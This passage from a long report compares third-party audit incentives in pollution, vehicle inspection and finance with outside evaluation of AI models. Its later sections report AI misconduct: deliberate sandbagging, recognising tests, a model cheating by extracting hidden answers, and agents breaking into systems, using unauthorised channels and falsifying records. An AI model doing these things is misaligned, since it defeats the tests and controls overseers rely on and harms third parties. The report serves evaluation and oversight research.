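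The study also did not test whether plants would pay for stricter audits, because research funds financed the central pool. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform would cost $1,300 per plant and bring benefits of $7,300, but they warn that these estimates depend on strong assumptions.

The regulator slowly adopted much of the package. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, reports that the board approved random allocation, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012, and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also says that the 2015 guidelines require random assignment. Adoption shows that the reform was practical for a regulator, but not that its effect lasted. The trial ran for only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

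### Vehicle inspectors and customers who can go elsewhere

Vehicle inspections offer evidence on what happens when customers can choose their inspector. Many American states license private garages to test car emissions, and most drivers just want to pass. New York fixes the price of a test, so garages have to compete in other ways.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 New York stations from 2007 to 2010. For each additional rival within 0.2 miles, a station's pass rate was 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points higher. Since only 7% of cars failed, this is roughly one extra pass for every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

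Leniency is a more likely explanation than other differences between busy and quiet areas, although the study is observational. Stations that served only their own organisation's fleet, and had no customers to lose, showed no such increase. The effect was also concentrated in cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate. Stations had a reason to be lenient, because failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the following year.

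New York also carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its stations in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. That enforcement may have prevented worse cheating, but it did not remove the link between competition and pass rates.

A study of Chile found a much larger effect. The Chilean government decides how many firms may inspect vehicles in each local market and sets their prices through public tenders. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) used more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old to compare results before and after a new competitor arrived. Pass rates at the existing stations rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions part of the inspection rose about 5 points from 90%, so stations rejected about half as many cars for emissions as before. The increase was largest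 where one firm had previously had a monopoly.

These results may be compatible with those from New York. Barahona and colleagues argue that most of the damage occurs when a monopoly ends, and that New York's stations already faced so much competition that another rival changed little. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms compete, they also found almost no effect, even though other evidence suggested that stations there were misreporting.

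The Chilean study was not a randomised trial. Pass rates started to rise at least six months before the new station opened. The researchers think existing stations were building a reputation for easy passes, but something else in those markets may have been changing. They also found that fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% after a competitor arrived. The government had opened most of these markets to competition because the number of vehicles was growing, so extra traffic could account for part of that rise.

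The Gujarat trial changed both who chose the auditor and how the auditor was paid, and the evidence from Chile helps separate the two. Drivers in Chile paid for their inspections both before and after a rival arrived, but they could easily go elsewhere only afterwards. The rise in pass rates suggests that letting clients choose their tester can do great harm even if the method of payment stays the same.

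In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin propose giving each local market to a single firm, as Spain, Portugal and Ireland already do. The firm would still have to compete for the concession and could lose it for misconduct. Alternatively, the government could assign drivers to stations and tax those who switch. The researchers found little sign that competition improved service. Inspections did become 26% quicker, but the inspectors may just have been less thorough. In their April 2026 draft, the researchers call monopoly the only solution to the incentive problem, but in the paper's abstract they claim only that it is effective.

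Inspectors also adjust to the limit they enforce. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that after a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. As in Gujarat, a stricter limit achieves less if the inspector can choose what reading to report.

Conflicts of interest may affect supply-chain audits in a similar way. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues cite the Gujarat trial and a 2016 study of supply-chain auditors by Short, Toffel and Hugill as evidence that independence affects how well audits work. Stein and colleagues expect auditors chosen by the company under audit to be lenient in the hope of being chosen again, and auditors appointed by a public body to compete on quality. The comparison is idealised and draws on earlier research, and they note that many publicly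 appointed auditors also have conflicts of interest, such as consulting work.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators officially recognised certain agencies and used their ratings in financial rules, but the companies issuing the debt usually paid for the ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest this influenced the ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and that the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have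 more business at stake. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn (2011), who found that ratings rose when a third agency entered the bond market. Issuers were already paying for ratings before then, which suggests that competition also influenced them. Agencies may also have made honest mistakes about the risks, and none of these studies shows how much of the pre-crisis error came from the fees.

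### Financial auditing after Enron

The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from the company. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services auditors could sell to companies they audited. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that decides which firms may audit public companies, investigates them and can fine them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

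The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors examine the files from some of each firm's audits. By contrast, in a Gujarat back-check, engineers took a new sample from the plant. An inspector reading an audit file can see that the auditor skipped a step or accepted weak evidence, but may not discover a fraud that left no trace in the file.

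The Act had a committee of the company's board hire the auditor, but the company still paid. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, had supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

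The PCAOB's effect within the United States is hard to measure because the Act changed several rules at once for all public companies. Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, comparing auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. Stein and colleagues cite the study as evidence that an auditor's access to information affects audit quality, but its design bears more directly on a regulator's access to the auditor. The comparison is more informative than a simple before-and-after study, but countries that admit American inspectors may also regulate companies differently from those that don't.

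A few large firms dominate financial auditing, and each has a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that this can encourage honest work even when clients choose their auditors. But they think American experience shows that reputation is not enough without a regulator, even in a very concentrated market.

### Which remedies have causal support

The evidence is strongest for changing several incentives at once, as the Gujarat trial did. Support for most of the individual remedies is weaker.

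| Remedy | Best evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, a fixed central fee and back-checks, with accuracy pay in the second year | Randomised trial in Gujarat | Strong for the package in that setting |
| Ending the client's choice of tester | Arrival of competitors in Chile | Probably causal, though the reverse change would be a better test |
| Accuracy pay | Jump in reported pollution when bonuses began | Suggestive |
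| Back-checks alone | More accurate reports after a recent back-check | Tentative |
| A central fee alone | No separate test | Plausible, but easy to undermine if clients still choose |
| Inspecting auditors' files | Comparison of foreign auditors | Plausible, and weaker than a randomised test |
| Limits on consulting | Introduced with other reforms in 2002 | Plausible |

Regular rotation of auditors looks less promising on its own. Gujarat's old rules limited how long a firm could audit the same plant and required recertification, yet 29% of readings were falsely reported as compliant. Plants could replace one lenient auditor with another. Because nobody routinely repeated the measurements, the regulator couldn't tell which auditors were wrong, and the threat of losing certification was weak.

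Back-checks worked in Gujarat partly because a second engineer could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet a few days later. Back-checking is harder when the auditor has to judge a whole company, since two competent people may weigh the same evidence differently. Random assignment also becomes more expensive when an auditor needs months to understand a client. For financial audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the auditor for longer than a year, which gives the auditor time to learn the company's books while still preventing the client from choosing a lenient one.

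## Experiments on how much access an AI tester needs

Gujarat's regulator could learn how often its auditors were wrong by sending a second engineer to test the same chimney. The evidence on AI testers instead comes mostly from staged exercises, in which researchers build or choose models whose flaws they already know, then see whether a tester with a given kind of access can find those flaws.

### The case against black-box audits

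*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers who can only query a model will miss important flaws. People can send a model far more inputs than any tester could try, so the tester has to guess which ones will cause trouble. Guessing tends to miss rare failures, including backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on unwanted behaviour. The tester also can't separate the model from the filters around it, so a refusal may show only that a filter worked. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

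With white-box access, a tester can use gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, to find harmful inputs more efficiently than by trial and error. The tester can also fine-tune the model, training it further on a few examples, to bring back dangerous abilities that the developer tried to suppress. Activations may also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. Comparing conversations can reveal pandering but can't rule it out. If the activations held no trace of whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander.

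"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" recommends giving testers "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. A tester who knows what the developer has already tried can test for other problems, and one who can read the training data may be able to trace a fault to its source.

The paper surveys techniques but does not measure how many more flaws auditors find with them. It acknowledges that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks on language models, and that methods for interpreting activations are still imperfect. Three of its authors worked at Apollo Research, an AI evaluator with an interest in getting more access. But it is hard to dispute the paper's core argument that a finite number of queries can't rule out a failure without further assumptions. Experiments are needed to measure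 how much better white-box tools do in practice.

Cen and Alur take a more favourable view of black-box testing in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). They call it the minimum an informative audit needs, and point out that the same method works on any model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. They also write that its results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the model behaves the same way during a test as it does afterwards.

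### One hidden objective

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an early experiment on access by Marks and colleagues (2025). The experiment was an auditing game, in which one group gives a model a secret flaw and other people look for it. In this case, the flaw was a hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but the team that could only query the model through an API, the interface that software customers use, did not.

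The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but it is weak evidence. Only one team had to rely on the API, and it might have failed because its members lacked skill or had bad luck. The successful testers had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. That matters to a company deciding what to share, because the two carry different risks.

### Trading access for data and computing power

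Goyal and colleagues avoided the problem of small samples by simulating the auditors. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out an audit. They varied how much of the target model a probe could see, how many queries or transcripts it had to work with, and the probe's size, which was their measure of computing power. They repeated each combination 64 times. At the lowest level of access, a probe saw the model's answer. Higher levels added the numerical scores behind the answer, then the hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of the model's computation, from the output back towards the input.

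In the first of three tasks, the probe had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The targets were 1,650 small classifiers that the researchers had trained. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes. This makes sense because a fairness gap is calculated from a model's outputs, so a tester who can collect enough of them needs little else.

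In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's output for a different input, much as Arconic offered the result for its riveted panel when the BBA asked for fire data. To make the substitution hard to spot, the researchers chose a similar input that the model classified the opposite way with about the same confidence.

They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly picked manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly picked honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5. AUROC doesn't determine how many flawed products a tester would catch, because that also depends on the suspicion score at which the tester rejects an answer.

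Probes that saw only the model's final answer scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or how many queries they made. Access to the numerical score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added 0.06, and the first hidden layer, closest to the input, added another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Full access brought the average to roughly 0.69, which includes probes with very little data but is still far from reliable detection. A developer might also fake the internal numbers, although Goyal and colleagues think that would be harder than faking an answer.

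The third task was closest to the work of real AI evaluators. The probes had to detect lies by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation) told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model answered incorrectly when told to deceive but correctly when told to be truthful. The probes were given the question and the reply, but not the system prompt.

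| Transcripts for training the probe | AUROC without hidden layers | AUROC with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

A probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer did slightly better than one with 30 times as many transcripts and no hidden layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. For this kind of lie, a company could give a tester most of the benefit of white-box access by sharing a small part of the model's internals.

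However, the scores behind these averages differed widely between models. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. On the Mistral model, extra data could make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. An access rule based on one model could be too strict or too lax for another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the trained type but 0.67 on new ones. In one new type, a model chose a different answer from the one it would give under neutral conditions. On those lies, the probes for Mistral's model and Meta's Llama did no better than guessing, and using hidden layers made the results slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise signs of an instruction to lie, which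 would be absent when a model lies for another reason.

To train a lie detector, a tester needs replies already labelled as lies, and ordering a model to lie is an easy way to get them. This is a serious problem for certification because the lies that matter most for safety are the ones a model tells without being ordered to.

The experiment has other limits. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, and the language models were not the most capable ones from leading companies. A small neural network with a fixed set of queries also can't follow up a strange result as a human tester would, and other methods might achieve more with the same resources. The charts comparing resources may make the results look slightly better than they are, because they show the best of the 64 runs on the test data. The paper gives stronger evidence that the access needed varies with the question than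 it does for any particular amount of access.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Tests for dangerous abilities can also fail because a model does worse than it could, a behaviour called sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether people could detect it. The UK's AI Security Institute ran the exercise with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tests. The other three were not trained to underperform, though two had odd habits meant to mislead the testers. Marks and colleagues had not included such decoys, so their game gave little evidence about false alarms.

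The testers first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They caught one of the two sandbaggers, wrongly suspected all three innocent models, and declared only the other sandbagger fit for release.

Black-box evidence caused many of these mistakes. The sandbagger that the testers missed made errors like those of a weaker model, and it responded less to helpful prompts than some innocent models did. The testers also suspected an innocent model because it performed worse than they expected for its apparent size. A detector that read activations had correctly detected deception in the missed sandbagger, but it also raised false alarms elsewhere, and the testers did not trust it enough to act on it.

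In a second round, the testers had another 80 hours and could train the models. Using a single worked example of a test question, they made the sandbagger they had missed perform at its full level and so identified it. But they became less suspicious of the other sandbagger, which they had already caught, and finished with two correct judgements out of five. They ran out of time to apply the method to every test, and later analysis showed that it would have restored the other sandbagger's performance too.

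Training worked better for measuring ability than for proving that a model had hidden it. Scores on some tests also rose when the testers trained models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. This may matter less for certification, because a tester who wants to know how dangerous a model could be can use the higher score, whatever the reason for the lower one. Casper and colleagues note that a company can let outsiders fine-tune a model through an API without giving them its weights.

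Results from these games could overstate or understate how easy sandbagging is to detect. The researchers trained the sandbaggers directly, and such models may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms to serve a goal of its own. But a model that plans its deception in writing might be easier to catch. Taylor and colleagues could not estimate detection rates because they had only ten models, across a practice game and the main one, and a single team of testers. The testers had more time as well as more access in the second round, so access may not explain all of the improvement.

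### Models that can tell a test from real use

A model can also mislead testers by behaving better when it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". It is a particular problem for tests of how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it deceives its users.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish tests from real use, based on records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. AUROC ranged from 0.76, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest model tested scored highest among that company's models. All three companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

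The method affected the scores. Every model that judged the conversations found those written by Claude models more like real use, and a set of questions chosen for one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues asked the models about testing directly, so they treat the scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

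Some models write in their reasoning, unprompted, that they may be in a test. The reported rates vary so much between tests that a single figure means little. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives rates of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for some experimental models. But Li and colleagues cite tests for scheming in which the same Claude model reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. In its June 2026 documentation for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported a significantly higher rate than in earlier models.

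Counting written remarks also misses models that recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that when Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for written remarks. A tester with black-box access could not detect the unspoken awareness, and would see the written remarks only if the company also shared the model's written reasoning.

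A model's ability to recognise a test matters most if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of the model o3. The share of runs with covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts. An ordinary test therefore probably understated how often this model would misbehave in real use.

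Anthropic tried something similar with Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the activations linked to evaluation awareness. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's finding that this made the model modestly more likely to help with misuse and had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic offered a worrying explanation and an innocent one. The innocent one is that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, so it would also do this with real users.

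Other studies have found less cause for concern. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two of them. Knecht and colleagues found that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high score on Li's benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model games its tests, but a low rate of misbehaviour in a test the model recognised is still only weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

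A favourable test result is harder to interpret when the model may have recognised the test. This problem arose with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. OpenAI planted a second target in the software surrounding some difficult hacking problems, as bait for a model willing to cheat. An earlier model, Sol, attacked the second target most of the time, but Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the setup was easy to recognise as a test and that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in about half of the runs. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

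A model's reasoning doesn't always show whether it believes it is in a safety test. OpenAI found this difficult to determine for some models in its own research on such reasoning. A model could also recognise the test but misjudge what the testers wanted, and conclude that it should obey a dangerous instruction. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look either safer or less safe than it is.

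Apollo argues that evaluators need access to activations, written reasoning, fine-tuning and any tool the developer uses to suppress evaluation awareness. Apollo is itself an evaluator, so it is asking for access it would use. But the experiments on o3 and Claude support part of its case, because nobody could have run them with ordinary black-box access.

### Matching the claim to the access

Black-box access is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, provided the tester has checked that the model did not copy the answer or exploit a fault in the test. A failed attempt is stronger evidence that the model lacks an ability when the tester would have been more likely to find it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has an ability, and a tester would find it 60% of the time if it were there. A failed attempt lowers the chance to about 15%. If the model hides the ability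 so well that the tester would find it just 10% of the time, a failed attempt lowers the chance only to about 28%. A tester usually doesn't know which of these cases applies.

A tester with black-box access can also estimate how often a model does something, if the test resembles real use. If a model handles 1,000 randomly chosen requests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of such requests. That may be good enough for a fairness audit. But a model that answers a million requests a day could still fail up to about 3,000 times a day, and the estimate doesn't apply to users who are trying to make it fail.

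| Claim | Access that can support it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do something dangerous | Black-box | The model may have copied the answer or exploited the test |
| Its results differ between groups by a given amount | Black-box, with enough queries | The queries may not resemble real use |
| It can't do something dangerous | Fine-tuning at least, preferably without safeguards | A better method might still bring the ability out |
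| The answers come from the model under test | Internals, or control of the machine it runs on | Detection was weak even with internals |
| It isn't lying | Some internals, for familiar kinds of lies | Detectors often fail on new kinds |
| It will behave as well in use as it did in the test | No kind of access yet | The model may recognise the test |

If the tester ran the computer, the developer couldn't easily swap answers, so the experiments on substituted answers would be largely irrelevant. This is probably a simpler safeguard than a detector that reads hidden layers. Casper and colleagues suggest a related arrangement, in which testers work with the full model in a secure room at the company.

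Signs of bad intent are harder to interpret than signs of ability. A model that attacks a simulated company may be dangerous or may have worked out that the company isn't real, and a model that behaves well may also have recognised the test. White-box experiments can show that a model's belief about being tested affects its behaviour, as they did with o3. But the model may still detect other signs of a test after that belief is suppressed, so good behaviour then doesn't prove that it is safe. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, an outside evaluator once declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

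## What outside evaluators of AI models have been allowed to see

In those experiments, the researchers chose the models and decided how much access the testers had, but outside evaluators of commercial models get only the access the developer agrees to, usually under a confidentiality agreement. METR often publishes the terms of its work alongside the results, so its evaluations are the easiest to examine. Other evaluators may have had better or worse terms.

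### Testing models before release

OpenAI has let outsiders test its models before release since GPT-4 in 2023. In 2025, outside testers checked GPT-5 for signs of deception and for skills such as hacking, planning laboratory work and operating alone for long periods. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave testers early versions of models and some of its own results. Those working on cybersecurity and biology could try versions with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's written reasoning. This is more than black-box access, but OpenAI does not mention letting anyone inspect weights or activations.

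Time could also be short. METR said in 2025 that it had little time with OpenAI's o3 model.

Sometimes outsiders reviewed OpenAI's tests instead of running their own. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It judged that few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so it spent several weeks showing outside reviewers its methods and results. It changed the procedure in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions. Such reviewers can catch a weak method, but they depend on the company for the data.

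OpenAI's contracts give it considerable control over what testers publish. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI must approve their publications in writing. The company says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but its definition of confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own work and the terms of the contract itself. One contract excerpt that OpenAI has published exempts results from models that are already public. A tester with that clause could repeat a blocked test after the model's launch and publish the results, but not if the test required a version without safeguards that OpenAI never released.

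OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. Separating payment from the result removes the most direct conflict of interest. New York's garages didn't charge more for a pass either, but they still had a reason to keep customers happy. METR accepts free use of the models but no other payment for its assessments, and it still needs the company's permission to test the next model.

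### A result that depended on the scoring

In June, METR (2026) set out to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete on its own. Its measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

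OpenAI gave METR API access to the final version of Sol, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also answered questions about its internal findings. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored such attempts.

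| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. By comparison, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it estimated 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350.

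Each way of scoring the attempts in which Sol cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures means assuming that Sol could not have done the task honestly, while counting them as successes gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Access to Sol's weights would not have shown METR which rule to use. Tasks that are harder to cheat on would help more, and clearer instructions might too, since METR believes wording affects how often models cheat.

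METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies less on METR's own measurement than a reader might expect of an independent test.

METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected incidents in which Sol cheated and concealed what it did, and had reported them to METR. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies too. It added that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them, and that checking this would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

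That reassurance looks weaker in hindsight. METR published its findings on 26 June and later learned that OpenAI agents had gained full control of an internal software store that same day. OpenAI opened a security investigation only after the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. The following week, agents attacked another company without OpenAI's knowledge, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The attack shows that a company can catch many small incidents and miss a large one. It doesn't directly refute what METR wrote, because it came from test runs and METR had praised the monitoring of models in internal use.

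OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would review it only for confidential material, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone in response. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

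### Reviewing Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments that its models are safe enough. Such a review requires judging overall risk, and for that the evaluator needs documents more than access to the model.

In the first of these reviews, METR (2025) examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions the models might take by themselves. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public would not. METR asked for more evidence and received it in writing and in conversation. Both organisations revised their documents several times, and METR agreed that the risk was very low.

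This back-and-forth can improve a report, but it can also hide how weak the first version was. METR (2026) has since dealt with this problem by publishing two reviews of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the version dated 11 February and one of the revision Anthropic sent on 3 March. It also listed the differences between the two reviews. Labs that tested voting machines also let manufacturers correct and resubmit their products, but kept the failures confidential.

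The practice proved more useful in May, when METR (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's case. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research considerably before automating it completely.

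METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any major field. Some of this evidence appeared only after Anthropic released the model, so the review could not have been a condition of release.

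METR wrote an updated review to cover changes Anthropic had prepared to its report, though it recommends that readers start with the original. In the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

A certificate reading only "very low risk" would have concealed all this. The review is also good evidence that an evaluator on friendly terms with a company can criticise it in public. TÜV Rheinland's auditors, by contrast, played down the faults they found at PIP. But Anthropic did not have to seek a review every time. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic had the authority to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 report but had not done so.

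### One report on four companies

In early 2026, METR ran a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering 16 February to 16 March. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* looked at the models the companies were using internally, whether or not they planned to release them. This addresses Brundage and colleagues' worry about less controlled models running inside a company.

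Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether such models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the models could plausibly start a small one, but could not make one that would be very hard to shut down.

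METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could reveal. The companies could not veto the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. These terms were clearly better than those for the later evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

However, companies could withdraw unannounced at any point before they approved the use of their information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Certifiers offer makers similar protection when they keep a refusal confidential. Silent withdrawal could make the industry look safer than it is, because companies with bad results have the most reason to leave.

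Companies could also redact or anonymize information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it acknowledged was subjective. It also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It pushed back on relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but a less dependent evaluator might have written a harsher report.

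### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which each agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

METR had just called for independent inquiries into such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wanted them to establish what drove the misbehaviour and how it had arisen from training and deployment. The inquiry METR agreed with OpenAI on 29 July was narrower. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists seven questions, covering which models took part, their instructions, what they did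 and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym itself contributed.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the quality of the company's own investigation. OpenAI also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and continued to break into its systems after 13 July. OpenAI turned to advisers it had hired itself, including the security company CrowdStrike, for some of the excluded matters.

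Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did the work. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but could not search the company's systems themselves.

They also could not query the model responsible for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model and its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but could not change the conditions to see whether they would do it again.

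OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators also had a copy of the agents' main message board, which let them check whether the transcripts were complete. On their second visit, they took 15 messages about the attack, searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them, and found only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

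OpenAI then invited the team back for a third visit and supplied many more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the transcripts. They also found that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, which they had missed in the smaller set. A report based on the first two days would have been seriously incomplete, and without the message board the investigators might not have known how incomplete it was.

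### Relying on AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model processes). Three people could not read them in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also been based on Sol.

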